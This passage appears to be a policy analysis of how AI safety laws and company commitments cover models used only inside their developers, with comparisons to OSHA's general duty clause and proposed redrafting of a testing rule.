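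The Midas Project comes closer to comparing promises with conduct by tracking changes to company policies and alleged violations. It sees "a consistent pattern" in which commitments give way when they conflict with releasing a model. But a list of violations leaves out the promises companies kept, so it cannot show how often they keep them.

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and reported that it had finished one set of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. It judged the risk minimal in every case. The missing techniques matter more than the delay, because a test that underestimates a model can place it below a threshold it has actually reached.

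A more serious lapse came to light in August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post, notes that Anthropic had disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a filter against chemical and biological misuse. Care fell despite a written promise, but the company disclosed the lapse publicly. Crowding out cannot explain the lapse, because this pathway has one of the most detailed lists of safeguards in the policy.

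Anthropic's policy now provides for an outside compliance check about once a year. The check will cover whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether the results were safe. To see whether the policy's thresholds have crowded out other testing, a reviewer would also need records from before and after Anthropic adopted them, showing how it tested models and dangers that the thresholds do not cover.

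## AI systems used only inside the company that built them

Suppose the company that makes the medicines assistant also trains a model that only its engineers can use. This model edits the assistant's code and changes how the assistant converts a child's weight from pounds to kilograms. As a result, the two clinics get wrong doses for children. The rule that requires testing "before public release" never applied to the engineers' model, because the public couldn't use it. The policy's opening sentence did apply, because the assistant is a product and it harmed the people who used it.

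AI companies call this kind of use *internal deployment*. It can be a stage before release, or it can last for a model's whole life. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. Anthropic's staff used early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 more and more widely while the company was still training it.

### Why release became the usual trigger

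Most duties under product law begin when goods reach the market. A toaster that never leaves the factory can harm only the people who work there, and workplace law protects them. Once sold, it can also harm strangers who cannot inspect the factory. A sale also gives inspectors a date, a seller and a product they can buy and test.

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, argue that recent AI laws took their assumptions from this model: development ends before deployment begins, risks come from outside use, and duties start at market entry. These assumptions fit a public chatbot fairly well. Users complain about it, researchers test it and journalists write about it, so a regulator can hear of problems even if the company doesn't report them.

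Safety requirements written for public chatbots fit an internal research model badly. Companies often give their researchers "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An internal model may also be able to read and change private code, start training runs and direct other models, none of which a company would let a public chatbot do. An employee who rewrites the model's instructions, carelessly or on purpose, could make it do something harmful.

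There are good reasons for the looser restrictions. The company knows who its users are, and some safety research needs a model that does not refuse requests. But those reasons mostly concern misuse by people, and they are less reassuring when a model makes its own mistakes while it has access to important systems.

Internal models also tend to be the most capable ones. METR found in early 2026 that companies' internal models were on average about two months ahead of their public ones, according to Pistillo. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

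### How four sets of rules treat internal use

Kwon and Casper compared three laws with one bill, as they stood in January 2026. The laws are California's SB 53, New York's similar RAISE Act, and the EU AI Act, together with its code of practice, which sets out how makers of general-purpose models can comply. The bill is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (AIREA), which two US senators introduced in September 2025.

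| Framework | Does internal use bring duties? | What the authorities learn |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Probably, but the boundaries are untested | A general description of the company's safety process, and reports of serious incidents |
| SB 53 | Yes, for large developers | Confidential summaries every quarter, and incident reports within 15 days |
| RAISE | Yes, for large developers with a link to New York | The same summaries, incident reports within 72 hours, and a register of developers |
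| AIREA (proposed) | Yes, but enforcement begins at release | Code, data and models on request, if officials know whom to ask |

They found three gaps that recur across the four frameworks.

The first gap is unclear scope. SB 53 and RAISE both define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so developers must publish the required reports when they release a model. Both also require large developers to review their risk assessments before they deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". Neither defines "extensively", which could refer to the number of staff using the model, the hours of use or how much the company relies on the results.

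The missing definition of "extensively" has a limited effect because three other duties don't depend on the word. Large developers must also explain in their published safety frameworks how they assess the risks of internal use, send the quarterly summaries, and state in any incident report whether internal use was involved. A manager who decides that a model's internal use is too light to count as extensive has a reason to skip one review, but the company is not exempt from the other duties.

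AIREA would require every covered developer to hand over code, training data and models on request. But it prohibits only deploying a model without complying, and it defines deployment as giving access "outside the custody of the developer". A company that ignored a request about a purely internal model would break the law, but on Kwon and Casper's reading the bill has no means of enforcing the request.

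The second gap is that the rules treat assessment as something a company does at fixed points, but an internal model can change every day as engineers train it on the company's code and connect it to new tools. The EU code requires a new assessment when capabilities change materially, and the two state laws let developers set their own criteria for disclosing modifications. Suppose a company reassesses a model after any single update that improves its performance by 5% or more. Twelve weekly updates of 2% each would improve it by about 27% (1.02^12 ≈ 1.27) without triggering a reassessment. The company could avoid this by measuring the change since its last assessment, but the rules don't require this.

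The third gap is that regulators lack information. A regulator usually has to know that the law covers a company before it can demand documents, but the company holds the facts that would show this. New York's register partly solves this by making large developers identify themselves, though it does not list their internal models. California instead protects employees who report concerns. Incident reports also help, but they arrive after something has gone wrong.

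Kwon and Casper compared the wording of the rules, which shows what a company could lawfully leave undone but not how carefully any company tests its internal models. They leave open whether the limited coverage reflects sensible priorities or an accident of drafting, and the answer probably differs between the laws. California and New York wrote separate clauses about internal use, which suggests they chose to limit public reports to released models. AIREA's limited coverage looks more like an accident, because it has officials evaluate the risk of losing control of AI systems, which can arise before release, but ties its only sanction to release.

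### Whether the EU AI Act covers internal use

No clause in the AI Act plainly includes or excludes internal deployment. Pistillo treated the question as open in May 2026. The amendments that took effect in July changed deadlines, registration and the AI Office's powers, but they don't settle the question.

The argument for coverage begins with Article 2(1)(a), which applies the Act to providers "placing on the market or putting into service AI systems" in the EU. Article 3(11) defines putting into service as supplying a system for first use to someone else "or for own use in the Union". If the medicines company lets engineers in its Dublin office use its coding system, it appears to have supplied the system for its own use. The company also seems to be a "deployer", which covers any organisation using an AI system under its authority.

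General-purpose models are harder to bring under the Act. Article 2(1)(a) mentions putting *systems* into service but mentions *models* only when a provider places them on the market. By negative implication, a model that stays inside the company is outside the Act. Pistillo's best reply relies on recital 97, under which a provider's model counts as being on the market when the provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. A model needs tools, permissions and an interface before engineers can do much with it, so most useful internal models would already be part of a system.

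But recital 97 also contains an exception, which Pistillo mentions only in a footnote. The duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that summarises the company's meetings would probably qualify, but one that writes the assistant's code probably would not, because the company needs that code to serve the clinics. A model that only looks for better ways to train its successor is a less clear case, because the company could argue that none of its current products depends on it. A regulator that relied on the helpful part of recital 97 would find it hard to ignore this exception.

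Opponents of coverage can also point to two research exemptions. One of them, Article 2(8), excludes research, testing and development that take place before a provider places a system on the market or puts it into service. This exemption cannot settle the dispute, which is about whether internal use counts as putting a system into service. If internal use does count, Article 2(8) exempts training and testing the coding model, but not the engineers' daily work with it.

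Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company builds and uses for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo reads this exemption narrowly, because "sole purpose" rules out a general model that also writes product code, and recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research. On this reading, a small model that researchers train to deceive so that they can study deception would be exempt, but a model that makes the company's training process more efficient would not.

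Pistillo borrows from the EU's chemicals law, REACH, to distinguish the two kinds of research. REACH limits "scientific research" to work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, and treats work on scaling up production as product-oriented. The comparison is only suggestive, since Pistillo admits that some pure science is enormous, such as the Large Hadron Collider, and that "scientific research" in the GDPR is broad enough to include technological development and privately funded work. A discovery about how models learn may also start as science and end up in next year's product.

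On balance, the "own use" argument is persuasive for AI systems and weaker for models that a company never intends to release. Even for systems, bringing a coding tool within the Act's scope would add few duties, because coding is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, although ranking job applicants is. The duties that matter most for a powerful coding model are those for general-purpose models with systemic risk, and whether they apply depends on the contested reading of recital 97. The Act would also be unlikely to apply if the company confined both the model and its output to staff in the United States.

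If a company later releases a model with systemic risk in the EU, it must assess and reduce that risk throughout the model's life, including development before release. This duty would therefore cover months of internal use, although the detailed report to the regulator is due only when the model reaches the market. There is serious uncertainty about whether the duty also covers models the company never releases.

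### Keeping a model inside for good

That uncertainty became more important in late 2026. More than two dozen people familiar with the discussions told Mills that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use and whether to train new ones at all.

Current American practice would give the government less warning of a model used only inside the company that built it than of one planned for release. According to the legal publication Lawfare, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the administration's approach by December as amounting to approval before release.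 The 30-day period is counted back from the release date, so it would not apply to a model the company never planned to release.

Withholding a model could therefore reduce a company's duties even if nobody intended it. The employees in Mills's report were worried about danger, and some feared that executives would put profits first. Their proposal would protect the public from outsiders who might misuse the model. It would do much less to protect against a model that damages systems it can already reach, and it would leave fewer people outside the company able to notice the damage.

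An Anthropic spokesperson similarly told Mills that "[k]eeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models. Anthropic thus publicly accepted a general duty on the internal pathway, but a statement to a reporter does not specify what an engineer should do before connecting a new model to the company's code.

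Mills also describes a possible middle course, in which companies offer products in fields such as science and mathematics but keep the underlying model to themselves. In the EU, recital 97 would treat a model built into such a product as being on the market. The model's status is less clear if the company sells only results from it, such as the design of a new drug.

### Anthropic's 14-day wait

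On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a more specific rule, which Häggström (2026) quotes in full in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier of capabilities, Anthropic will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Anthropic calls this an experiment.

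The rule places an explicit duty on the internal pathway, starting when training ends. It does not cover other internal uses, so engineers could use the model on the first day to write code for a customer's product. It is also unclear how the rule applies to unfinished versions. If staff use them during training, as they did with Opus 4.6, some research on the next model could take place before the 14 days begin. Anthropic may intend to prevent this, and could make that clear by adding a sentence about unfinished versions.

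Forecasters disagree about how much the wait is worth. Häggström calls it inadequate and imagines six more generations of Claude before a dangerous point. Six 14-day waits would total only 84 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, expects a shorter delay but views the wait more favorably. In the forecasting model Lifland uses, applying the wait throughout the period of rapid progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Researchers could presumably keep using the previous model during each wait, which would explain why the total delay is shorter than the waits combined. Lifland also values the practice the wait would give companies, and stresses that the estimates for a longer version are very uncertain.

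A stated waiting period could also replace judgement. If tests on the tenth day raised a worrying question that would take a month to answer, a manager might still start using the model on the fifteenth, because the rule no longer forbade it. Nobody can yet know whether this will happen, since Anthropic announced the rule less than a week before 5 December. To find out, a researcher would need to know how long Anthropic waited before using new models when it had no rule. If earlier models typically sat unused for three weeks while staff tested them, a 14-day minimum might shorten the wait.

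Anthropic has also delayed training when no stated rule required it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei disclosed the delay alongside the new commitment. According to Lifland, the delay was six weeks but would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continued. The delay is still evidence of care on the internal pathway, although a company preparing for new laws has reasons to be seen taking care.

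### Triggers in the proposals before Congress

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has long advocated risk assessments for "commercially released models". In passages of the essay that Lifland quotes, Amodei now proposes much earlier assessments, each time a company starts training a frontier model or deploying one internally. The government could block either step, and the waiting period would be 60 to 90 days, up from Anthropic's 14.

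The bills before Congress in early December 2026 start their duties at different points:

| Bill | Main trigger | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Release | Approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act | Developer's size, in the July version | Risk frameworks, audits and incident reports, but no binding federal safety standards in the revised version |
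| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Internal or external deployment | Tests by government evaluators working inside the company |

The original version of the FRONTIER Act, summarised in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), would impose heavier duties on larger developers. A company's size doesn't depend on whether it releases a model, so a size-based trigger can cover internal use in a way that MONITOR's approval requirement cannot. How much the trigger affects internal use depends on the individual duties, because documents such as model cards normally accompany a release.

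The SAFE AI Act covers internal use most directly. Hashim and colleagues report that it would also let a government body limit how fast capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight, which could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the bill would not take effect for 18 months, and in December it was only a draft with one Republican sponsor.

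### Telling a gap from neglect

Suppose an outsider learns that a large Californian developer has used a powerful model internally for five months without publishing a safety report. The missing report is lawful because SB 53 requires one only when the developer makes the model available to others. If the developer also left the model's risks out of its quarterly summaries, it may have broken an explicit duty. Neither omission is an example of crowding out, in which explicit requirements weaken unstated duties.

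The general duty of care in American negligence law can still apply where neither of those laws does, because it does not depend on whether a company has released its model. The Hugging Face incident showed that a company's unreleased models can harm outsiders. But negligence law is mostly enforced after an injury, and it gives nobody the right to inspect a model beforehand to check that the company is being careful.

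Under Pistillo's reading of the EU's AI Act, a company that treats its internal models as exempt is neglecting its duties. If a court rejected that reading, the company would instead have been using a gap in the Act. Until a court decides, a critic should describe the company as relying on a disputed interpretation.

Crowding out would probably show in the timing of tests. A company that once tested each new model before giving it to staff might move the tests to the weeks before release because the law requires a report then. The total amount of testing could stay the same while staff used untested models for months. No public record appears to show this happening. Quarterly summaries might not include test dates, but the embedded evaluators Anthropic has begun working with could ask for them.

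## Ways of drafting rules so that the general duty still applies

The clinic company could have prevented the argument about its pilot by adding one sentence to the testing clause: "Teams must take reasonable care in every other use too." The team leader could then have inferred little from what the clause left out. Drafters have several such devices. Most change how people read a rule, and some make it harder to choose a pathway because it lacks duties. None gives engineers more time, so where checked work is displacing unchecked work, better wording will do little unless someone also checks the other pathway.

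### A general duty stated first

The simplest way is to state the general duty before any detailed rule. Readers are then less likely to assume they are exempt from the duty wherever a later clause doesn't mention it. It also gives people who have met a stated minimum a reason to ask what else the situation requires.

The US Occupational Safety and Health Act has combined a general duty with specific standards since 1970. Section 5(a)(1) requires every employer to provide a workplace "free from recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. Section 5(a)(2) requires employers to follow the detailed standards issued by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). David Michaels, a former head of OSHA, explained in a speech reported by the trade magazine ISHN that the general duty exists because the agency cannot write a standard for every hazard.

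Employers are equally bound by both duties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The OSH Act*, and OSHA carries the burden of proof for both. But the general duty takes more proving. OSHA must show four things:

1. The workplace contained a hazard.
2. The employer, or its industry, recognised the hazard.
3. The hazard was causing or likely to cause death or serious physical harm.
4. A feasible measure would have removed the hazard or materially reduced it.

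If a standard requires a guard rail, OSHA can usually skip the argument about whether falls are dangerous and whether rails prevent them.

### The solvent at the tank factory

In the early 1980s General Dynamics built Abrams battle tanks in Detroit. Hydraulic oil leaked into the hulls during assembly, and workers cleaned it up with a freon solvent, sometimes several gallons at a time. An OSHA standard limited average exposure to 1,000 parts per million over an eight-hour shift, which did little to protect against short, heavy exposures. A worker who spent five minutes in air at 50,000 parts per million and the rest of the shift in clean air would average about 520 (50,000 × 5 ÷ 480), well within the limit, even though 50,000 is enough to disturb the heartbeat.

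In September 1983 a worker named Charles Paling poured solvent into a tank, ventilated it for about 45 minutes, climbed back in and lost consciousness. He spent six days in hospital. OSHA cited the company under the general duty clause.

General Dynamics replied that it had complied with the freon standard and that the standard displaced the general duty. It relied on *expressio unius*, the canon that naming one thing implies excluding others, and on 29 CFR 1910.5(f). Under that regulation, an employer who meets a standard also meets the general duty, "but only to the extent" of the condition or practice the standard covers. An administrative judge accepted the company's argument, even though the general duty comes first in the statute.

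The D.C. Circuit appeals court rejected the argument that a specific standard excludes the general duty in *International Union v. General Dynamics Land Systems Division* (1987). The Occupational Safety and Health Act plainly imposes both duties, and the Latin maxim supports that argument only if one already assumes that the standard excludes the general duty. The hazards also differed, since the standard dealt with average exposure over a shift and the citation concerned short exposures in enclosed spaces.

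The court then considered the harder case of a standard that addresses the hazard inadequately. An employer may rely on such a standard unless they know it will not protect workers from that hazard. An employer who knows this must do more to protect them, "no matter how faithfully he observes that standard".

This is a fair compromise because it spares an honest employer from being judged with hindsight, but it also gives a less honest employer a reason not to investigate.

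The case went back for a decision on the facts and ended in September 1991, almost eight years after the citation. In *General Dynamics and Systems Division, Inc*, OSHRC, the commission that hears such disputes, found that the company had broken the general duty. It set the penalty at $900 instead of the $9,000 OSHA had proposed. It also found that the breach was not wilful, because General Dynamics had issued safety bulletins and bought ventilators. Wilfulness is harder to prove under a general duty because the duty prescribes no particular remedy that an employer could ignore.

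How the tanks were overlooked matters more for drafting than the legal ruling. After an earlier accident in a conveyor pit, General Dynamics had surveyed the plant, listed its confined spaces and written entry procedures for them. The tanks were not on the list, and the union's own survey missed them too. The only reason the company later gave for not using the procedures in the tanks was that it had never identified the tanks as confined spaces. Evidently, a general duty in a statute does not by itself ensure that precautions are taken in the plant. The case does not prove crowding out, because nothing suggests that workers in the tanks were safer before the list existed.

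### How often OSHA uses the clause, and how often it wins

The best available figures concern heat, for which OSHA had no specific standard. Caplan and Yuengert's *It's Getting Hot in Here* reports at least 348 heat citations under the general duty clause between 1986 and 2023, about nine a year nationwide. Enforcement rose after OSHA began a national programme on heat, but Postal Times' *OSHA's Proposed Heat Illness Prevention Standard Is at the White House* reports only 53 citations in almost two years.

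According to a legal commentary on JD Supra, the commission accepted that heat was a hazard in a group of cases against the US Postal Service, but threw out four of the five general duty citations because OSHA had not shown a feasible and effective remedy. Michael Felsen, a retired Labor Department lawyer, said in Bloomberg Government's *Safety Agency Eyes New Limits on Catch-All Enforcement Clause* (2025) that general duty cases are hard to win and take much more work than others, but that the general duty clause is the only fail-safe for hazards that no standard covers.

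Five postal citations are far too few to give a success rate, and heat may be an unusually difficult hazard because nobody can control summer temperatures. The clause can also have more effect than it did in Detroit. Michaels pointed to a $191,000 settlement with a cardboard maker whose Connecticut plant had put 170 workers in danger. Citation counts also leave out any employers who supplied water and shade because the duty existed.

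### Savings clauses

A savings clause states that specific rules leave other duties in force. It addresses the inference that a duty the rules do not mention does not apply, and the habit of treating a minimum as sufficient. Similarly, the words "only to the extent" in 1910.5(f) limit the protection to what the standard covers. The AI Act has savings clauses for data protection law and for the high-risk requirements that apply alongside its transparency rules.

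A savings clause adds one sentence to a rule, but it preserves only existing duties, and it may not preserve all of them. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a woman injured in a 1987 car without an airbag sued its maker. The federal car safety law had a savings clause, under which meeting a federal standard did not exempt anyone from liability under common law. The US Supreme Court still blocked her claim, by five votes to four, because the government had deliberately let carmakers choose among several restraint systems, and a duty to fit airbags would have removed that choice.

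A drafter can avoid this kind of dispute by naming the exemptions that the savings clause does not affect. For example, "small developers need not publish a report, but must still take reasonable care" preserves both the exemption and the duty.

### Open lists and a duty to search

Saying that a list is incomplete makes readers less likely to assume it covers everything, although survey participants often read "include" as introducing a complete list anyway. The larger weakness is that an open list doesn't make anyone responsible for finding what is missing.

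The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers of the most powerful models to look for risks beyond the four they must always assess: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy drawn mainly from the code, sets out how a company might do this. Staff review possible harms to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, using incident reports and material from regulators and research institutes. They then select any further risks that stem from the model's advanced capabilities and could do significant damage at scale.

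In the August 2025 version of the specimen, the company also describes in its model cards which risks it considered and why it included or excluded each one. A developer could still write only "considered economic security, not significant", but that would give a reviewer a claim to challenge, which an omission would not. The search for risks also removes the advantage of not knowing about them, which the General Dynamics ruling left in place.

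The search covers only large-scale harm, so wrong doses at two clinics would fall outside it. It also takes skilled people away from testing the named risks.

Open-ended lists can also widen an exemption. In *Occupational Safety and Health Standards; Interpretation of the General Duty Clause* (2025), OSHA proposed to stop applying the General Duty Clause to hazards that are inseparable from certain risky professions. It expected the change to affect only about 1,500 employees, but it stated that its list of exempt sectors was incomplete and asked the public whether to make it exhaustive.

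### Written reasons for a claimed exemption

Requiring a company to write down why a rule does not apply mainly helps to stop it from choosing a pathway to escape its duties. It also slows down a team leader who would otherwise settle the matter in conversation. The AI Act requires this of providers who claim the Article 6(3) exception for their systems.

Requiring reasons for an exemption burdens everyone who claims one honestly, and the reasons may tell the reader little. British listed companies must either follow a code of corporate governance or explain why they do not. Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud found in *Corporate Governance in the UK* (2010) that compliance rose over time, but companies that departed from the code often gave stock explanations. A drafter can make stock answers harder to give by asking a factual question, such as "Who could this pilot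 harm, and what will stop it?"

### Several triggers, including time and change

People can avoid a rule with only one trigger by staying just short of that trigger. Adding alternative triggers, any one of which is enough, makes avoidance harder. This states the duty explicitly on more pathways, so it relies less than the other devices on readers to infer that the duty applies.

Under METR's specimen policy, the company runs lighter tests each time effective compute (training computation adjusted for better methods) doubles, before new teams get access, before the model gets new tools, and before it runs significant internal operations. The company runs a full assessment after any material change, and at least every six months for the most capable models on the market. It can skip the six-monthly assessment if, for example, the model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within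 a month. The six-month schedule catches gradual drift that nobody notices, such as from a long run of small weekly updates.

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state commissioned from a group of academics, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommend choosing what triggers a rule based on the rule's purpose. A rule meant to spare start-ups might use revenue, while a rule against misuse might use the results of tests for dangerous abilities. They advise against using training computation alone, but accept it as an easy first filter. They also want regulators to be able to replace the measure as well as update its threshold.

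A developer can count users only after release, so a trigger based on user numbers cannot require care during training. Bommasani and colleagues also warn that a rule may fail if each company alone decides whether the rule applies to it, and cite New York's experience with hiring audits.

They considered general measures of company size mostly unsuitable because small firms can build influential and risky models. California still included a revenue test in SB 53, which it enacted later that year.

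More triggers also mean more false alarms. Suppose each of three independent triggers misses 30% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. If any one trigger is enough to require testing, only 2.7% of dangerous models escape it (0.3³), but 27% of harmless models must be tested (1 − 0.9³). Real triggers tend to fail together, so the gain in safety would be smaller.

### Rules against arranging matters to avoid a trigger

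People have long avoided tax and banking rules by stopping just short of a threshold. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and Congress made it a crime to split a payment to evade the report. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), a gambler had paid off a casino debt with cheques bought at several banks, each for less than $10,000. The US Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the government had not proved that he knew splitting payments was illegal. Congress removed the need for that proof the same year.

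Rules like this target the choice of pathway directly, but they depend on purpose, which is hard to prove. A developer that stops training just below a threshold can say that it was saving money, and it may be telling the truth. Rules that add related activities together avoid this problem because the regulator need not ask why anyone split them. The EU's Digital Markets Act targets the same conduct by forbidding large platforms from dividing their services to escape its thresholds. But adding activities together will sometimes catch a company that had good reasons for keeping two projects apart.

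### Objections to relying on a general duty

Vague duties may give people poor notice of what they must do. General Dynamics complained that even experts disagreed about what counts as a confined space, and the official definitions did differ. The commission answered that fainting workers and three formal grievances had been enough notice. This reasoning works better for hazards that have already hurt someone than for new ones.

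OSHA's 2025 proposal grew out of a related complaint about the agency's authority. OSHA had used the general duty clause to make SeaWorld keep its trainers away from killer whales, and a court upheld the citation in 2014. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, dissented, saying he did not believe Congress had used such vague words to let officials remake sports and entertainment. The Regulatory Review's *Proposed OSHA Rule Is Dangerous for Workers and the Law* argues that his real objection was to the policy, because he thought it paternalistic to protect people who choose dangerous work. A general duty is open to this objection about authority each time someone applies it to a new activity.

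Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) analyses the economics of choosing between a rule and a standard, such as "reasonable care". In Kaplow's account, lawmakers fill in the content of a rule before people act, whereas a court or regulator fills in much of the content of a standard afterwards. A rule costs more to write but less to use. If writing the rule costs an extra F and each use saves s, the rule is worth writing when it will apply to more than F/s cases.

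Suppose a detailed test for public releases costs an extra $2 million to develop and saves $20,000 in advice and argument per release. It pays for itself after 100 releases. A similar test wouldn't be worth developing for an unusual kind of pilot that happens only four times. On this reasoning, a drafter should write detailed rules for common pathways and leave rare ones to a general duty, which is roughly what American workplace law does.

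Another objection to that arrangement, also from Kaplow, is that when advice is expensive, people may not buy it and will guess what a vague standard requires. Small companies without lawyers are most likely to guess wrong, or to do far more than they need to. A regulator can reduce the cost of advice by publishing its decisions, so that each decision in a hard case gives the next company something closer to a rule.

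The remaining worry is that a general duty may undo an exemption that legislators meant to grant. If a law exempts small developers from testing and a court then finds them careless for not testing, the exemption has little effect. Drafters can prevent this by stating what the exemption removes and what it leaves in place, as in the sentence about small developers above.

### What nobody has tested

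No study appears to have tested any of these devices directly by measuring care on an unlisted pathway with and without it. The survey question about "include" comes closest, for open lists, but it measured how people read a list, not what they did next. The only support for stating the general duty first is indirect, from Chen's experiment with reminders. The British study of governance codes judged the quality of companies' explanations, not whether writing them made anyone more careful. The case for savings clauses, alternative triggers and rules against avoidance rests on legal experience and arithmetic.

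### Redrafting one clause

Consider an invented clause: "Before public release of a model above threshold T, the developer shall test for X." A version that uses all the devices might read:

1. The developer shall take reasonable care to prevent its models from causing serious harm, from the start of training until it withdraws them. Nothing below limits this duty.
2. The developer shall test a model for X if its total training computation exceeds T, or if it performs about as well as models above T on the regulator's published tests.
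3. The developer shall do so before anyone outside the company uses the model, before the model can change important internal systems, every six months while it is in use, and after changes that could materially increase X. Changes since the last test count together.
4. With each test, the developer shall look for serious hazards other than X, and record which it considered and why it set any aside.
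5. A developer that decides not to test a model above one-tenth of T shall first record its reasons.
6. Anyone who materially modifies a model is the developer of the modified version.
7. The regulator may disregard any arrangement whose main purpose is to avoid a test.
8. Passing the test for X satisfies paragraph 1 only as regards X, and only if the developer does not know that the test is inadequate.

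The two versions treat four cases differently:

| Case | Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| A model just below T | No test | A test if it performs like models above T, otherwise written reasons |
| Internal use | No test unless the company later releases the model | A test before the model can change important systems |
| A hazard other than X | Nothing | A recorded search, and reasonable care to deal with what it finds |
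| A modified model | Unclear who must test, or whether anyone must | A test by the modifier if the changes could materially increase X |

Suppose T is 10^25 operations and a developer stops at 9 × 10^24. Under the new wording, it can no longer rely on the number alone and has to compare the model's performance with that of larger models, which is a real expense. If its records show that it stopped there to escape the test, paragraph 7 applies as well. A start-up that trains a model with 10^22 operations does not have to record any reasons, but it still owes reasonable care.

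Internal use is harder to define, because "important internal systems" is as vague as "extensively" in SB 53. A company would probably draw up a list of such systems. Unless someone then checked what the list leaves out, the company would repeat the mistake with the tanks.

Suppose X is help with biological weapons, and the model turns out to be good at breaking into hospital networks. The old clause doesn't require the developer to do anything about this. The new one requires the developer to look for such dangers and act on them, but it doesn't specify a test or passing score for hacking. A regulator who thought the response too weak would face the same burdens of proof that make OSHA's heat cases hard to win.

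For modified models, the duty under the new wording depends on what a change does rather than how much computation it took. This closes the gap left by the EU's one-third rule, under which nobody may be responsible for a small but dangerous modification. It also requires a firm adapting a large model to write recipes to consider whether its changes could increase X. The answer will nearly always be no, and the original developer could publish guidance that lets the firm reach it in minutes.

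Replacing fifteen words with eight paragraphs, as the redraft does, is itself a risk because a longer list looks more complete. A reader who sees only paragraphs 2 to 8 has more reason than before to think they cover everything. Whoever turns the clause into a checklist should therefore include paragraph 1, preferably as a question that staff must answer for each new use of a model: "What harm could this do that none of the tests below would catch?"
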